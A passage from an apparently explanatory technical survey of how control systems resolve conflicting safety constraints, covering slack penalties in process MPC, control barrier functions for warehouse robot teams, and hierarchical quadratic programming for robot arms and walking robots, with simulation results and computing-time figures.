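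The simulated disturbance moves the top temperature to 106 °C and the middle temperature to 221 °C, both of which are absolute limits. The top must then warm up while the middle cools down, but in the paper's model, the valve that cools the middle also cools the top, and the valve that warms the top also warms the middle. Calculating the first step with that model shows that the controller can lower the middle temperature only to about 219.7 °C, with the cooling valve fully open and the top held at 106 °C. This breaks the rank 2 limit on the middle temperature by about 0.2 degrees, the rank 3 limit on the top temperature by 0.5 degrees, and the rank 9 limit on the valve. If ranks 2 and 3 were swapped, the top would reach 106.5 °C, but the middle would fall only to about 220.2 °C. In the simulation, the controller meets all nine limits again a minute after the disturbance.

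There are 185 computed weights, because each limit applies at many points along the horizon and each point has its own rank. All but six equal the minimum of 1. Counterintuitively, the largest weight, 113.9, belongs to the second-ranked limit, while the top-ranked limit has a weight of only 1. A rule of thumb that makes each rank ten times as heavy as the next would require a weight of 100 million for nine ranks, which could cause numerical problems. Vada and colleagues doubt that hand-picked weights can reproduce a strict ranking in every state, and they recommend strict ranking for the most important limits that a controller may relax, such as alarm and shutdown limits.

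The evidence comes from one disturbance in one linear simulation. The method also assumes that the controller can always meet the absolute limits. If it cannot, the optimization problem again has no solution. Computing the weights took 76 minutes on a PC of the time, though this happens before the plant starts. Shortening the horizon for the temperature limits from 40 samples to 5 cut the computing time to under a minute and gave the same simulated result.

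The weights were attractive mainly because they saved time, since the controller did not have to solve a separate program for each rank. That advantage matters less now, at least for small problems. Arnström and Garofalo resolve six ranks one after another within the 10-millisecond control interval of a simulated car. They also point out that the ordinary split into hard and soft constraints is a ranking with two levels.

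### Short violations and small ones

Even when the limits are ranked, the controller must still trade off the size of a violation against how long it lasts. Suppose a temperature will exceed its limit whatever the controller does. One plan keeps it 1 degree over for ten samples, and another keeps it 4 degrees over for two. A linear penalty totals 10 for the first plan and 8 for the second, so the controller chooses the short, large violation. A quadratic penalty totals 10 and 32, so the controller chooses the long, small one.

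Which plan is better depends on the damage. If metal fails above a certain temperature, the peak matters most. If the product made while the temperature is too high can't be sold, duration matters more. An engineer who picks a quadratic penalty because it makes the problem convenient to solve is also choosing between limiting the peak and limiting the duration, perhaps without noticing.

The conflict between ending a violation quickly and keeping it small is sharpest in plants with inverse response, where an output first moves the wrong way. In a boiler drum, for example, cold feedwater shrinks the steam bubbles, so the water level falls before it rises. Adding water fast gets the level back above its lower limit sooner, but makes it dip further first. Scokaert and Rawlings (1999) studied the extreme version of this policy, in which the controller finds the earliest time from which it can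 stay within the limits permanently, and ignores them until then. This ends the violation as early as possible, but the violation may be large. Hovd and Braatz (2004), in *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights*, report that weights that vary along the prediction horizon can improve control of these plants.

Vada and colleagues also favour short violations. For each limit, they give later points on the horizon higher priority than earlier ones. If the model is exact and the state stays within a bounded region, this order guarantees that all violations end in finite time. The fractionator simulation gave the same result when all points for a limit had equal priority.

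### The case for slack and the case against it

The main argument for slack is that the controller can always find a solution, provided that every limit that might be impossible to meet has slack. The controller can then keep working towards its limits during a disturbance. Slack can also help keep control stable. Qin and Badgwell warn that strictly enforcing output limits can make the control of a plant with inverse response unstable.

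Quadratic slack also responds smoothly to changes in the weights. When the weights on u ≥ 2 and u ≤ 1 change slightly around equality, the quadratic answer stays close to 1.5, while the linear answer jumps between 1 and 2. Adding the two penalties can combine their advantages, because the linear part makes the penalty exact and the quadratic part discourages large violations. *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees* (Zeilinger, Morari and Jones, 2014) uses such a combination. It also notes that standard soft constraints keep the program feasible but cannot guarantee that the controlled plant is stable, and it presents a version that can.

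The argument against slack is that it lets the program trade a safety limit against other goals. The program breaks the limit whenever doing so improves the rest of the objective, which may be production or energy use, by more than the penalty for the violation. With a quadratic penalty, this happens whenever a limit prevents a better result, as limits normally do in a plant run close to them. Engineers can allow for this by setting the limit in the program somewhat inside the real one, but they have to know how large the violation can get. They usually choose how far to soften a limit by trial and error, according to *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance*, an analysis of hard and soft limits in MPC.

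Such violations are also easy to miss, because the solver reports an optimum however large the slack is. DMC-plus, by contrast, shuts itself off with a warning if a large disturbance prevents it from bringing an output such as a tank level to rest. Qin and Badgwell suggest using a soft constraint there so that the controller can keep running. That would probably control the tank better, but the operators would lose the warning. A plant that uses slack on safety limits therefore needs a separate alarm on the slack.

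### Slack that a larger penalty cannot remove

Recent work gives bounds on how far slack can weaken a safety limit. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, study mobile robots that cross each other's paths in narrow corridors. Their controller is a barrier QP with slack δ in the safety condition:

dh/dt ≥ −γh − δ

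The objective includes the penalty pδ²/2. If δ never exceeds some value δ_max, then h can start at or above −δ_max/γ and never fall below it. The paper proves that such a δ_max exists as long as the robots' positions and speeds stay within a bounded region. The engineer can then make up for the slack by building h with a larger safety margin than the robots need. In this problem h is measured in square metres, and the enlarged margin d₀ protects the real margin d if

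d₀² ≥ d² + δ_max/γ

The same paper shows that the engineer cannot avoid the larger margin by raising the penalty p, because in some states even full braking does not satisfy the safety condition without slack. Suppose the robots are standing still with h = −1 and γ = 1.3. Braking cannot change h when nothing is moving, so dh/dt is zero and the condition requires δ ≥ 1.3, whatever the value of p. In general, the necessary slack is the amount by which the condition fails when every robot brakes fully.

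The car that approached a slower one at 30 metres per second was in the same position. Under full braking, its h falls at 14.7 metres per second, but the headway condition with γ = 1 allows it to fall at no more than 5 metres per second. If the headway rule had slack, the program would need at least 9.7 metres per second of slack, whatever the penalty for using it.

Some slack is still a matter of price, because the program accepts it to stay closer to the nominal command. Rostomyan and colleagues bound the total by

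δ_max ≤ √(δ_needed² + 2B/p)

where δ_needed is the largest slack that any state in the region makes necessary, and B is the most that the rest of the objective could gain by not braking fully. Raising p shrinks only the second term. When no slack is necessary, cutting the bound to a tenth takes a penalty a hundred times larger.

The enlarged margin makes every crossing take more time and space, since the robots keep further apart than they need to. No collision occurs in the simulations, which use two robots with a radius of 1 metre, an enlarged margin of 4 metres and a penalty of 1,000. But the paper does not report δ_max for these robots, so it is unclear how much of the 4 metres is needed to cover the slack. An engineer can at least compute the necessary slack at every step and subtract it from the slack the program used. If most of the slack was necessary, either the controller should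 have acted earlier or the safe set is too large for the brakes. If most of it was unnecessary, the penalty is too low.

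## Warehouse robots whose safety constraints exclude each other

The two robots crossing in a corridor had one safety constraint between them. In a busy warehouse, a robot has a constraint for every robot and person nearby, and it may be able to satisfy each one alone but not all of them together. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to measure how often this happens. Its method is called OntoCBF.

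The simulated floor measures 12 by 12 metres. Two drones and four wheeled carriers take goods from a pickup station to a drop station, two rovers patrol, and four people walk around at up to 0.8 metres per second, ignoring the robots. Robots must stay at least 0.3 metres from each other. Ground robots must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and drones at least 1 metre. Payloads must be kept at least 0.8 metres from people, or 2 metres if hazardous. Ground robots must also avoid a restricted zone that drones may cross.

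OntoCBF derives each robot's constraints from an ontology, a formal description of classes and the relations between them. If the ontology classifies a LightDrone as a drone and drones as aerial robots, and aerial robots must keep 1 metre from people, a reasoning program applies that rule to the LightDrone. A new type of robot therefore gets its constraints without anyone writing them out. Each robot solves its own barrier QP twenty times a second.

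### Braking barriers and shared responsibility

The barrier function for a pair is the stopping-distance rule from the vehicle and the wall, written as a speed:

h = √(2A(d − D)) − w

Here d is the distance between the two robots, D is the distance they must keep, w is their closing speed, and A is their combined braking deceleration. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop in time. For example, if two carriers can each brake at 1 metre per second squared, A is 2. At 1.3 metres apart, with D = 0.3, they may close at up to 2 metres per second. The program limits how fast h can fall by requiring dh/dt ≥ −γh³.

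Both robots in a pair have to brake, but each solves its own program, so OntoCBF splits the required braking in proportion to what each robot can deliver. When a drone that can brake at 2 metres per second squared meets a carrier, the drone does two thirds of the braking and the carrier does one third.

When a robot has to avoid a person, it must do all the braking itself and allow for the person accelerating towards it at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. For a carrier this leaves A = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it has to start braking much earlier for a person than for another carrier.

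### Single-constraint failures and conflicts

Wu and colleagues distinguish conflicts between constraints from single-constraint failures. In a single-constraint failure, one barrier condition requires more braking than the robot can produce, even though the barrier function h is not yet negative.

Single-constraint failures come from overestimating how hard a robot can brake. A HeavyDrone inherits every constraint that applies to drones, but it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, half as hard as the standard model. In one test, run from 91 starting states, a HeavyDrone flew towards a goal behind a person who was walking straight at it. When the controller used the standard drone's braking figure and a gain of 30, every encounter produced a single-constraint failure, and in 48 percent of them the drone came too close, once to within 0.75 metres. With the same figure and a gain of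 1, only 1 percent of encounters produced a failure, and the drone always kept its distance. A low gain can therefore hide a wrong braking figure. With the correct figure, there were no failures at any gain.

The robot can provably always satisfy each condition alone, as long as h is not negative and the braking limit used in the barrier is no higher than the robot's true limit. This is because the braking barrier, unlike the headway rule for cars, already includes a braking limit, and no condition requires harder braking than that limit while h is not negative.

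Every loss of safety therefore begins with a conflict between conditions. If every robot's program is feasible and the robots apply the solutions, every h stays positive. So before any h reaches zero, some robot involved must have had an infeasible program. No single condition can make a program infeasible while h is non-negative, so that robot's conditions must have excluded each other.

The proof assumes continuous time, people who stay within the acceleration limit, and constraints that start with a positive h. The last assumption can easily fail in a warehouse. A carrier that picks up a hazardous payload 1.5 metres from a person immediately breaks the 2-metre rule. OntoCBF postpones such pickups until there is enough room. Without this check, the share of runs with a violation rose to between 72 and 98 percent, depending on the scenario.

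### Three carriers in a line

Three robots sometimes cannot avoid conflicts, which makes the theorem less reassuring. Wu and colleagues give a general construction of such cases, and the carriers' figures fit it.

One carrier stands still while two others, one 33 centimetres to its left and one 33 centimetres to its right, move towards it at 0.3 metres per second. The required distance is 30 centimetres, so there are 3 centimetres to spare on each side. With A = 2, the barrier for each side allows a closing speed of √(2 · 2 · 0.03), or about 0.35 metres per second. The outer two carriers are 66 centimetres apart and closing at 0.6 metres per second, and their barrier allows 1.2, so all three barriers are positive.

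But each outer carrier needs 4.5 centimetres to stop. If both brake as hard as they can, they end up 57 centimetres apart, and the middle carrier needs 60 to keep its distance from both. Swerving does not help either, because in the 0.3 seconds available the carriers can move only a few centimetres sideways, and two of them still come within 29.9 centimetres of each other. (In the paper, a "collision" means breaking the required distance, and the machines need not touch.)

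The mistake is in A. The barrier for the left-hand pair relies on the middle carrier accelerating right at full strength, and the barrier for the right-hand pair relies on it accelerating left at full strength. The middle carrier's program requires at least 0.87 metres per second squared in both directions at once. This infeasibility is intrinsic, as defined in the first section, because no controller could keep the team safe from that state, even one that commanded all three carriers.

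Using a lower braking value in the barriers makes robots start braking earlier, but it moves the problem to larger groups. If the barriers use a fraction θ of the true braking, a line of more than 1 + 1/θ robots can still be in a state where the barriers are positive but a violation is unavoidable. Four robots are enough if the barriers use half the true braking, and twelve if they use a tenth.

Some conflicts arise only because the split is fixed. In the paper's example, a drone hovers between a person 1.1 metres away and a second drone flying towards it at 1 metre per second. The two drones need 1 metre per second squared of braking in total, and the split assigns each of them 0.5. The hovering drone must therefore accelerate towards the person at 0.5 or more, but its constraint for the person requires it to accelerate away at 0.3 or more, so its program is infeasible. Every constraint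 would hold if the approaching drone braked at 1.4 and the hovering one accelerated away from the person at 0.35.

Wu and colleagues checked 78,837 states that the original team visited. In 7.6 percent of them, at least one robot's program was infeasible. In 5.6 percent, no joint action of the whole team satisfied all the barrier conditions, so a central controller would have removed about a quarter of the infeasible cases. Some of the rest may be due to the gain, since the check tested whether the barrier conditions could be met, not whether a violation was unavoidable.

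### Violations in the simulated warehouse

The main experiment compares OntoCBF with a filter that uses an engineer's table of distances and braking figures for the original robots and loads, with default values for anything else. A more cautious version of the engineer's table treats anything unlisted like the weakest and most restricted listed item. The results table gives the percentage of 40-second runs with at least one violation. In its last column, a trained policy replaces the simple controller that drives each robot towards its goal.

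| Scenario | Hand-written table | Cautious table | OntoCBF | OntoCBF with trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team, 8 robots | 20 | 20 | 22 | 12 |
| New robot classes | 89 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| New class of hazardous payload | 99 | 20 | 22 | 12 |
| New combinations of robot and payload | 100 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| Original classes, 32 robots | 67 | 67 | 70 | 65 |

The hand-written filter does well on the team it was written for. With new classes, it violates safety in 89 to 100 percent of runs, mostly because it lacks a constraint. For example, it lets an unlisted drone come within half a metre of a person, although the rule for drones is 1 metre.

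OntoCBF has no missing constraints, but it still violates safety in 20 to 70 percent of runs. The cautious table is at least as safe in every scenario, though most of the differences are small for samples of 100 runs each. However, it applies the restricted zone to unlisted drones, which are allowed to cross it, and with the new robot classes it makes only 65 percent as many deliveries as OntoCBF. The ontology therefore lets the warehouse add new machines with a smaller loss of deliveries, but it is not safer than a pessimistic default.

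The violations were mostly short. With the filter, the robots spent an average of 0.3 to 2.4 seconds of each 40-second run in violation, depending on the scenario. Without it, they were in violation for most of the run. The median deepest intrusion was 10 to 17 percent of the required distance, or 10 to 17 centimetres where the rule is 1 metre.

The theorem about conflicts held up in all 466 violations that Wu and colleagues traced, each of which began within a second of a conflict in one of the robots involved. Only 1.9 to 3.3 percent of all robot time steps came that soon after a conflict, so the link can hardly be a coincidence. In 56 to 68 percent of the violations, the robot was not moving towards the person or robot it came too close to. A carrier with a hazardous payload has to back away from a person who walks up to it, not just stop.

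The 70 percent figure for 32 robots is less bad than it looks, because that floor is four times as large and has four times as many people, so it is no more crowded. If four separate warehouses each had a violation in 22 percent of runs, at least one of them would have a violation in about 63 percent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a floor of the same size becomes more crowded, although the share of infeasible programs did rise from 1.2 to 2.2 percent.

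The experiment does not measure injury, and simulation cannot show how real people would behave. They might step aside, which would prevent many of these violations. They might also move more suddenly than the proof allows, since anyone who goes from standing still to 0.8 metres per second within a second exceeds the assumed acceleration limit. The simulated robots know their neighbours' positions and speeds exactly, and their brakes perform as specified whatever load the robots carry.

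In its one test of bad information, a faulty transponder labels a worker as a rover for three seconds. A filter that accepts the label keeps only 0.3 metres from the worker, and 60 of 100 runs had a violation during the fault or shortly after. OntoCBF detects the conflict because nobody can be both a person and a rover. It then keeps the last consistent labels and brakes the robots, which cut the number of runs with a violation to 4. This works only because the labels contradict each other. If an object is labelled only as an "entity", the ontology gives it no constraints.

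### What a robot does during a conflict

When a robot's program is infeasible, OntoCBF switches to one with a penalty. The penalty is 1,000 times the sum of the squared amounts by which an action fails each barrier condition. The robot takes the action within its actuator limits that minimizes this penalty plus the squared distance from the nominal command.

Like the quadratic penalties in chemical plants, this divides the shortfall between the constraints. The middle carrier in the line, constrained equally from both sides, would stay roughly where it is. The result is more troubling for the hovering drone. One condition requires it to accelerate towards the person at 0.5 metres per second squared or more, and the other requires it to accelerate away at 0.3 or more. The penalty is lowest halfway between these limits, so the drone would accelerate towards the person at about 0.1 to help keep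 its distance from another drone. This happens because a shortfall counts the same whether it endangers a person or a machine.

Weighting people's safety more heavily would reduce this but not rule it out, for the reasons given in the section on slack. Wu and colleagues say a next step is to add priorities that favour people.

### Training a policy to avoid conflicts

A conflict can begin while every barrier is still positive, so it may be better to keep robots out of states where constraints conflict. Wu and colleagues tried to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error on a numerical reward. The policy adds a limited correction to the command that drives the robot towards its goal, and the filter then adjusts the result. The reward rises as robots approach and reach their goals. It falls when the filter intervenes, when a robot breaks a constraint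 or drives too fast, and when a program is infeasible, even if the conflict does no harm.

They trained it three times, using only the original team, and tested it in every scenario. The rate of infeasible programs fell by 18 to 41 percent, with the smallest drop at 32 robots. The share of runs with a violation also fell, as the table shows, and the number of deliveries barely changed.

The evidence that people were safer is weaker. The average time in violation fell in every scenario, but the fall was statistically clear only for the new combinations of robot and payload. With 32 robots, one of the three trained policies spent slightly more time in violation than the simple controller, though that difference could be due to chance. Without the filter, the trained policy violated the safety constraints in every run, so it learned to work with the filter and could not replace it. The training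 also gives no guarantee for any particular state.

### Ruling out conflicts in advance

*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* gives conditions under which several barriers can never conflict, even when actuators are limited. Two barriers are called non-interfering if the directions in which they push the action are never more than 90 degrees apart. An engineer can design non-interfering barriers separately, as long as each design uses only part of the available actuator strength. The barrier QP, which can use the full strength, then always has a solution. For example, if a machine can accelerate at up to 1 along each of two axes, it is enough to design every barrier for accelerations whose sizes on the two axes add up to at most 0.83.

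The paper's example is a point moving into a corner between two walls. If the corner is a right angle or wider, the barriers are non-interfering. In a sharper corner, moving directly away from one wall brings the point closer to the other, and the point can arrive too fast for any action to satisfy both barriers. The paper then uses a search that finds states where two or more barriers are zero and no action satisfies them all, adds a new barrier that excludes a group of these states, and repeats until none are left. For the sharp corner, the new barrier is an imaginary wall across the tip that limits how fast the point may approach without ruling out any positions.

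A crowded warehouse does not meet the first condition. A robot between two others, or between a robot and a person, has constraints that push it in opposite directions. The search is possible in principle, but it would have to cover the positions and speeds of every nearby robot and person, and an engineer would have to repeat it for each new team. It may also exclude every state.

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, consider upper and lower limits on several quantities, such as a drone's height and tilt. They prove that the barriers for all these limits are compatible if there are as many quantities as control inputs and the inputs can steer each quantity independently. The only constraints that oppose each other are then the two limits on the same quantity, and as with the two walls of the corridor,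 some action always satisfies both. The solution can be written as a formula, which is useful in aircraft, where requirements often rule out running an optimiser in the control loop.

The condition is restrictive even for one machine. The drone in the paper moves in a vertical plane and has two inputs, thrust and turning force. Limits on height and tilt use up both, so the method cannot also limit the drone's sideways position. A warehouse robot that controls its acceleration in two directions also has two inputs, but it may have to keep its distance from five neighbours. The proof also leaves out actuator limits, and the example of the three carriers depends on them. A warehouse could come closer to meeting the condition by giving each robot its own rectangular area, but this would slow traffic, and people would still walk into those areas.

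A third approach merges all the constraints into one. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025) combine the barriers for hundreds of obstacles into a smooth approximation of the smallest barrier. The drone's program then treats the obstacles as a single "virtual obstacle", a weighted average of the real ones. Combining 10,000 obstacles took 3.4 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

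The drone also has to keep its thrust positive, which can conflict with avoiding the virtual obstacle only when that obstacle lies exactly along the direction of thrust. Harms and colleagues show that such states have zero volume in an idealised version of the method, where only the nearest obstacle counts, and that the drone can leave them at once. If the drone does enter one, the program has to relax one of the two constraints. Obstacles can also still conflict after they are merged. When two are equally near on opposite sides, their average can fall on the drone itself, and then no action changes the barrier at that instant. Harms and colleagues call it impractical to check for this in flight and rely on the idealised case.

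The method worked on a real quadrotor that used the 400 obstacle points nearest to it. The drone flew through a cluttered hallway, and then through a forest while an operator tried to crash it. It kept its distance from the obstacles in both flights, although the merged barrier's value dipped slightly below zero in the hallway and often did so in the forest, where there was some wind.

Those obstacles stood still and the analysis sets no upper limit on what the motors can do, whereas the warehouse carriers move and their motors are limited. If the three carriers in a line used a merged barrier that closely followed the smallest of the three individual barriers, the merged barrier would still be positive in the state described above, and two of the carriers would still come too close to each other.

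## Robot arms and walking robots that rank their constraints

The hovering drone in the warehouse would accelerate towards a person because its penalty treats a shortfall in the person's constraint like a shortfall in any other. A strict ranking prevents this by making the controller first come as close as possible to satisfying the person's constraint. The controller then uses the other drone's constraint only to choose among actions that satisfy the person's constraint equally well. The hovering drone would then accelerate away from the person at 0.3 metres per second squared, as the person's constraint requires. Roboticists developed this method, hierarchical quadratic programming, for humanoid robots and have recently applied it to barrier constraints.

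### Strict order within one control step

Suppose a robot sets its velocity directly and can move at up to 1 metre per second along each of two axes, so u_x and u_y both lie between −1 and 1. Its nominal command is to stand still. It has three constraints, in this order:

1. A person is walking towards it, which requires u_x ≥ 1.5.
2. A shelf stands behind it, which requires u_x ≤ 0.2.
3. A second robot is to one side, which requires u_y ≥ 0.5.

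The controller solves four small programs in a row.

- The first finds the smallest violation of the person's constraint. Since u_x cannot exceed 1, that violation is 0.5.
- The second holds that violation fixed, which leaves only u_x = 1, and minimises the violation of the shelf's constraint. The result is 0.8.
- The third holds both violations fixed and minimises the third. Nothing has restricted u_y yet, so the violation is zero.
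- The last picks the remaining action closest to the nominal command, which is u_x = 1 and u_y = 0.5.

The robot retreats from the person at full speed, approaches the shelf faster than it should, and stays clear of the second robot. If the shelf were ranked first, u_x would be 0.2 and the robot would violate the person's constraint by 1.3.

A single program that weights the person's squared violation ten times as heavily as the shelf's also returns u_x = 1, but only because the robot cannot go faster. If the person walks more slowly and their constraint requires u_x ≥ 0.9, the strict order returns 0.9. The weighted program returns 0.84, which violates the person's constraint even though the robot could have satisfied it, for the reason given in the section on slack variables.

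In *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, Escande, Mansard and Wieber trace the method back to robots with more joints than their main task needs. A controller from 1991 carried out each task using only the joint motions that left more important tasks undisturbed. It could handle targets, such as a hand position, but not limits. Kanoun and colleagues added limits in 2011 by solving a series of quadratic programs like the one above, which gives a result in lexicographic order.

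Some current humanoid controllers rank their tasks but do not rank their safety constraints against each other. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a controller that computes joint motions from ranked tasks and then passes them through a separate barrier filter. Every safety constraint therefore outranks every task, but this arrangement does not determine which safety constraint to relax when two conflict.

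### A walking robot and two dangerous regions

Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, ranked barrier constraints for the A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They proposed two programs. The relaxed program keeps the first constraint hard and adds slack to the second:

minimise λ_u·‖u − u_nominal‖² + λ_δ·δ², subject to dh₁/dt ≥ −α₁(h₁) and dh₂/dt ≥ −α₂(h₂) − δ

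The hierarchical program first solves a barrier QP for the second constraint alone and records the resulting value of dh₂/dt. The main program then keeps the first constraint hard and penalises the squared difference between dh₂/dt and the recorded value.

Both programs strictly rank the first constraint above everything else, but they weigh the second against staying close to the nominal command. Suppose the second constraint requires u ≥ 1, the nominal command is 0 and nothing else restricts u. With λ_u = 1 and λ_δ = 5, both programs return u = 0.83, so the robot violates the second constraint to stay closer to its planned path, even though that constraint conflicts with no other.

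In tests on the real robot, the first region contained boxes too heavy for the robot to push. The second was covered in artificial turf, with a lighter box in the middle. The robot had 20 seconds to follow a path to a goal about 5 metres away. With the relaxed program, it hit the lighter box but still reached the goal, and with the hierarchical program, it avoided the box.

This result may be due more to the weights than to the programs. If the two constraints conflict and the nominal command breaks the second, the two programs' formulas give the same action for the same weights. Lee and colleagues tuned the weight for the hierarchical program but do not report the relaxed program's weight in this experiment.

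They found that the weight strongly affects the robot's behaviour. In simulation, raising it kept the robot closer to the edge of the second region but further from its planned path. When the weight was very large, the robot strayed so far that it had trouble returning. They addressed this with a weight that grows as the robot goes deeper into the region. On the real robot, it was set to rise from 5 at the edge to 8.25 at half a metre inside.

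They chose these values by simulating many random pairs and scoring each run. The score multiplied the error in the final position by 1,000 and the total slack by 0.5. Tuning this way mostly rewards reaching the goal, so it is a questionable way to decide how much safety to give up.

With more than two constraints, a single program needs several weights. Lee and colleagues report that poorly chosen weights can reduce a low-ranked violation at the expense of a higher-ranked one. They therefore also propose solving one program per constraint and fixing each result before solving the next. They describe this order as strict, but each program still trades off its constraint against the nominal command. In the example above, this method would produce 0.83 and then keep the shortfall fixed in later programs.

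### The head before the hand

In *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Maithani, Arab and colleagues (2025) applied the relaxed program to a Franka Research 3, a robot arm with seven joints, working next to a person. A depth camera locates 34 points on the person's body 60 times a second. One barrier keeps the end of the arm away from the person's head, and another keeps it away from a hand. The head constraint and the joint speed limits are hard. The hand constraint has slack, and the program penalises the square of the slack with a weight β.

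The head therefore has strict priority over the hand, but only a weight protects the hand from the robot's task. This is partly deliberate, because a lower β lets the arm continue its task while a hand approaches slowly, which is useful when a person and the robot work together. Maithani and colleagues acknowledge that slow approaches may end in contact, and suggest a higher β for fast hand movements or sharp tools.

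They tested the arm in 40 runs while an operator moved their head and hand at random. The controller used slack on the hand's constraint in every run, peaking at about 0.2 to 1.0 metres per second. These figures do not show how often the two constraints conflicted, because with a finite β the program also uses slack to follow its task. In 38 of the 40 runs, the hand was on average closer to the arm than the head was, as a person's hand usually would be. The paper reports no runs of the real arm with an unranked filter.

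In the simulations, three balls, ranked red, blue and green, move towards a robot arm. The red ball's constraint is hard, while blue's has a weight of 500 and green's a weight of 250. Blue's priority over green is therefore a two-to-one weighting. If these two constraints conflict by 0.3 metres per second and nothing else affects the result, the controller relaxes the blue constraint by 0.1 and the green one by 0.2.

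The ranked controller never hit the red ball, while the unranked one sometimes failed to keep clear of high-priority balls. In the ten hardest runs, however, the ranked controller's closest approach averaged about 10 centimetres, compared with 14 for the unranked one, and its average tracking error was higher, at 0.70 instead of 0.40. A shorter distance makes sense because the ranking lets the arm go nearer to less important obstacles, but the balls started at random positions, so part of the difference may be chance.

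### An energy limit ranked below the feel of a handle

Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, use a strict order for a robot arm that a person holds by a handle, as in rehabilitation. Joint limits, torque limits and collision avoidance are hard. Below them are three levels:

1. Keep the force and torque at the handle as the nominal controller intended.
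2. Keep the arm's kinetic energy below a limit, with as little slack as possible.
3. Keep the rest of the arm's motion close to the nominal command.

The controller solves the levels in turn and holds each result fixed. The arm has seven joints, and the force and torque at the handle have six components, so fixing those leaves only one number the controller can adjust to try to meet the energy limit.

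In the first experiment, the nominal controller pulled the handle towards a target like a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre. Luo and colleagues suddenly moved the target by 20 centimetres, which produces a pull of 40 newtons and stores 4 joules. An ordinary barrier QP kept the energy below its limit but changed the force at the handle. The ranked controller applied exactly the intended force and let the energy exceed the original limit.

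In the second experiment, a simulated force of up to 25 newtons pushed the handle back and forth. Unlike the first experiment, this one also tested the opposite order, with the energy limit ranked above the feel of the handle. With that order, the controller no longer exceeded the limit to preserve the feel.

The order matters more here than in a weighted program. With the feel ranked first, the controller allows any amount of excess energy to avoid changing the handle force by even one newton. Luo and colleagues justify ranking the energy limit lower on the grounds that the safe amount of energy varies with the person and the circumstances, so nobody knows it exactly. But that uncertainty could just as well justify a stricter limit. If the limit is meant to prevent injury, ranking it above the feel is easier to defend.

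### When the top constraint cannot be met

A ranking settles conflicts below the top, but it still needs an answer for the top itself. In the example with the shelf, the person's constraint required u_x ≥ 1.5 and the robot could manage only 1. The controller found an action because even the highest-ranked constraint had slack. The systems above differ on this point, as does the solver that Arnström and Garofalo tested on a simulated car:

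| System | Top of the ranking | Below the top | If the top cannot be met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | Hard constraint for the heavy boxes | Weights | No solution |
| Arm near head and hand | Hard constraint for the head | Weights | No solution |
| Arm with a handle | Hard collision, joint and torque limits | Strict order | No solution |
| Simulated car | Hard steering limit | Strict order | No solution, but a steering angle within the limit always exists |

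Lee and colleagues assume that the walking robot can always keep its top constraint. Maithani and colleagues prove that their relaxed program has a solution whenever the original program has one. The proof is trivial, since setting the slack to zero recovers the original program, and it doesn't cover the cases for which they introduced the slack. Slack on the hand's constraint resolves conflicts between the hand's and head's constraints, but it cannot help if the arm is unable to satisfy the head's constraint even on its own. Suppose the gain is 1 per second and the head is 20 centimetres farther from the arm than the minimum distance, moving towards it at 1 metre per second. The arm must then retreat at 0.8 metres per second or more. If its joints allow only 0.5, the program has no solution.

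Luo and colleagues suggest guiding the operator away from such states, for example through a virtual reality headset. This might prevent some of them, but it does not specify what the arm should do when one occurs.

The car shows a better arrangement. Arnström and Garofalo prove that their method returns a solution exactly when the top set is not empty. In their example, the top contains only the mechanical limit on the steering angle, 30 degrees either way. Below it come limits of 8 degrees on how far the tyres may slip sideways, then the edges of the road, and then three obstacles. Everything below the steering limit can give way, so the controller always has an answer. (The paper's introduction ranks avoiding collisions above staying on the road, but the experiment reverses that order.)

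An engineer can do the same for a robot near people by making only the actuator limits hard and ranking the constraint that protects the person next, with slack. If no possible action fully protects the person, the controller still returns the one that comes closest. The section on the *Viking Sky* covers whether limits that protect the machine, as opposed to limits on what it can physically do, belong at the top.

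### Computing time

Solving several programs takes longer than solving one, and the early methods repeated much of the computation. In the 2011 series, every later program included the top-ranked constraints again. The solver must also find which limits are tight, meaning that the solution lies exactly on them, and this can change from level to level. Escande and colleagues describe a humanoid that must keep its balance while reaching forward with one hand and back with the other. Solving for the forward hand moves the centre of mass to the front edge of the area in which the robot can balance, and solving for the other hand then moves it to the back edge, so the solver must replace one tight limit with another.

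Their solver treats all levels as a single problem and reuses the calculations. A companion report, also by Escande, Mansard and Wieber (2013), counts the operations. With n unknowns and s constraints in p levels, the minimum is about

2n³ + n·p·(n + s)

For 50 unknowns and 100 constraints, solving six priority levels takes only about 15 percent more computation than solving one. Each time the solver adds a limit to the tight set or removes one, it needs another 10,000 to 12,500 operations, so four such changes add more computation than the five extra levels. The main way to reduce the number of changes is to start each control step from the previous step's tight limits, which are usually still nearly right.

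*Fast Resolution of Hierarchized Inverse Kinematics with Inequality Constraints* (2010) presented an early version of the solver that cut the solving time for a robot with 50 joints from around 5 milliseconds to around 0.1, then extended the method to handle limits. Herzog, Righetti and colleagues (2013) ran a series of ranked programs on a real humanoid that controls its joint torques, but had to simplify the problem to fit it into a fast control loop.

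Arnström and Garofalo compared their solver with two others, lexls and NIPM, on thousands of random problems with ten levels and 50 unknowns. Theirs was the fastest, especially when most of the constraints were limits rather than exact targets. They say the other two would have been too slow for the car's 10-millisecond control interval. Their solver took longer when there were more conflicts to resolve, so an engineer should test it on the worst conflicts the machine might meet. The average solving time in ordinary driving would underestimate how long those take.

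Computing time hardly matters for a simple ranking. Maithani and colleagues' single program took 0.16 milliseconds of a 16.6-millisecond cycle, and the controller spent most of that cycle waiting for the camera.

### Jumps in the command

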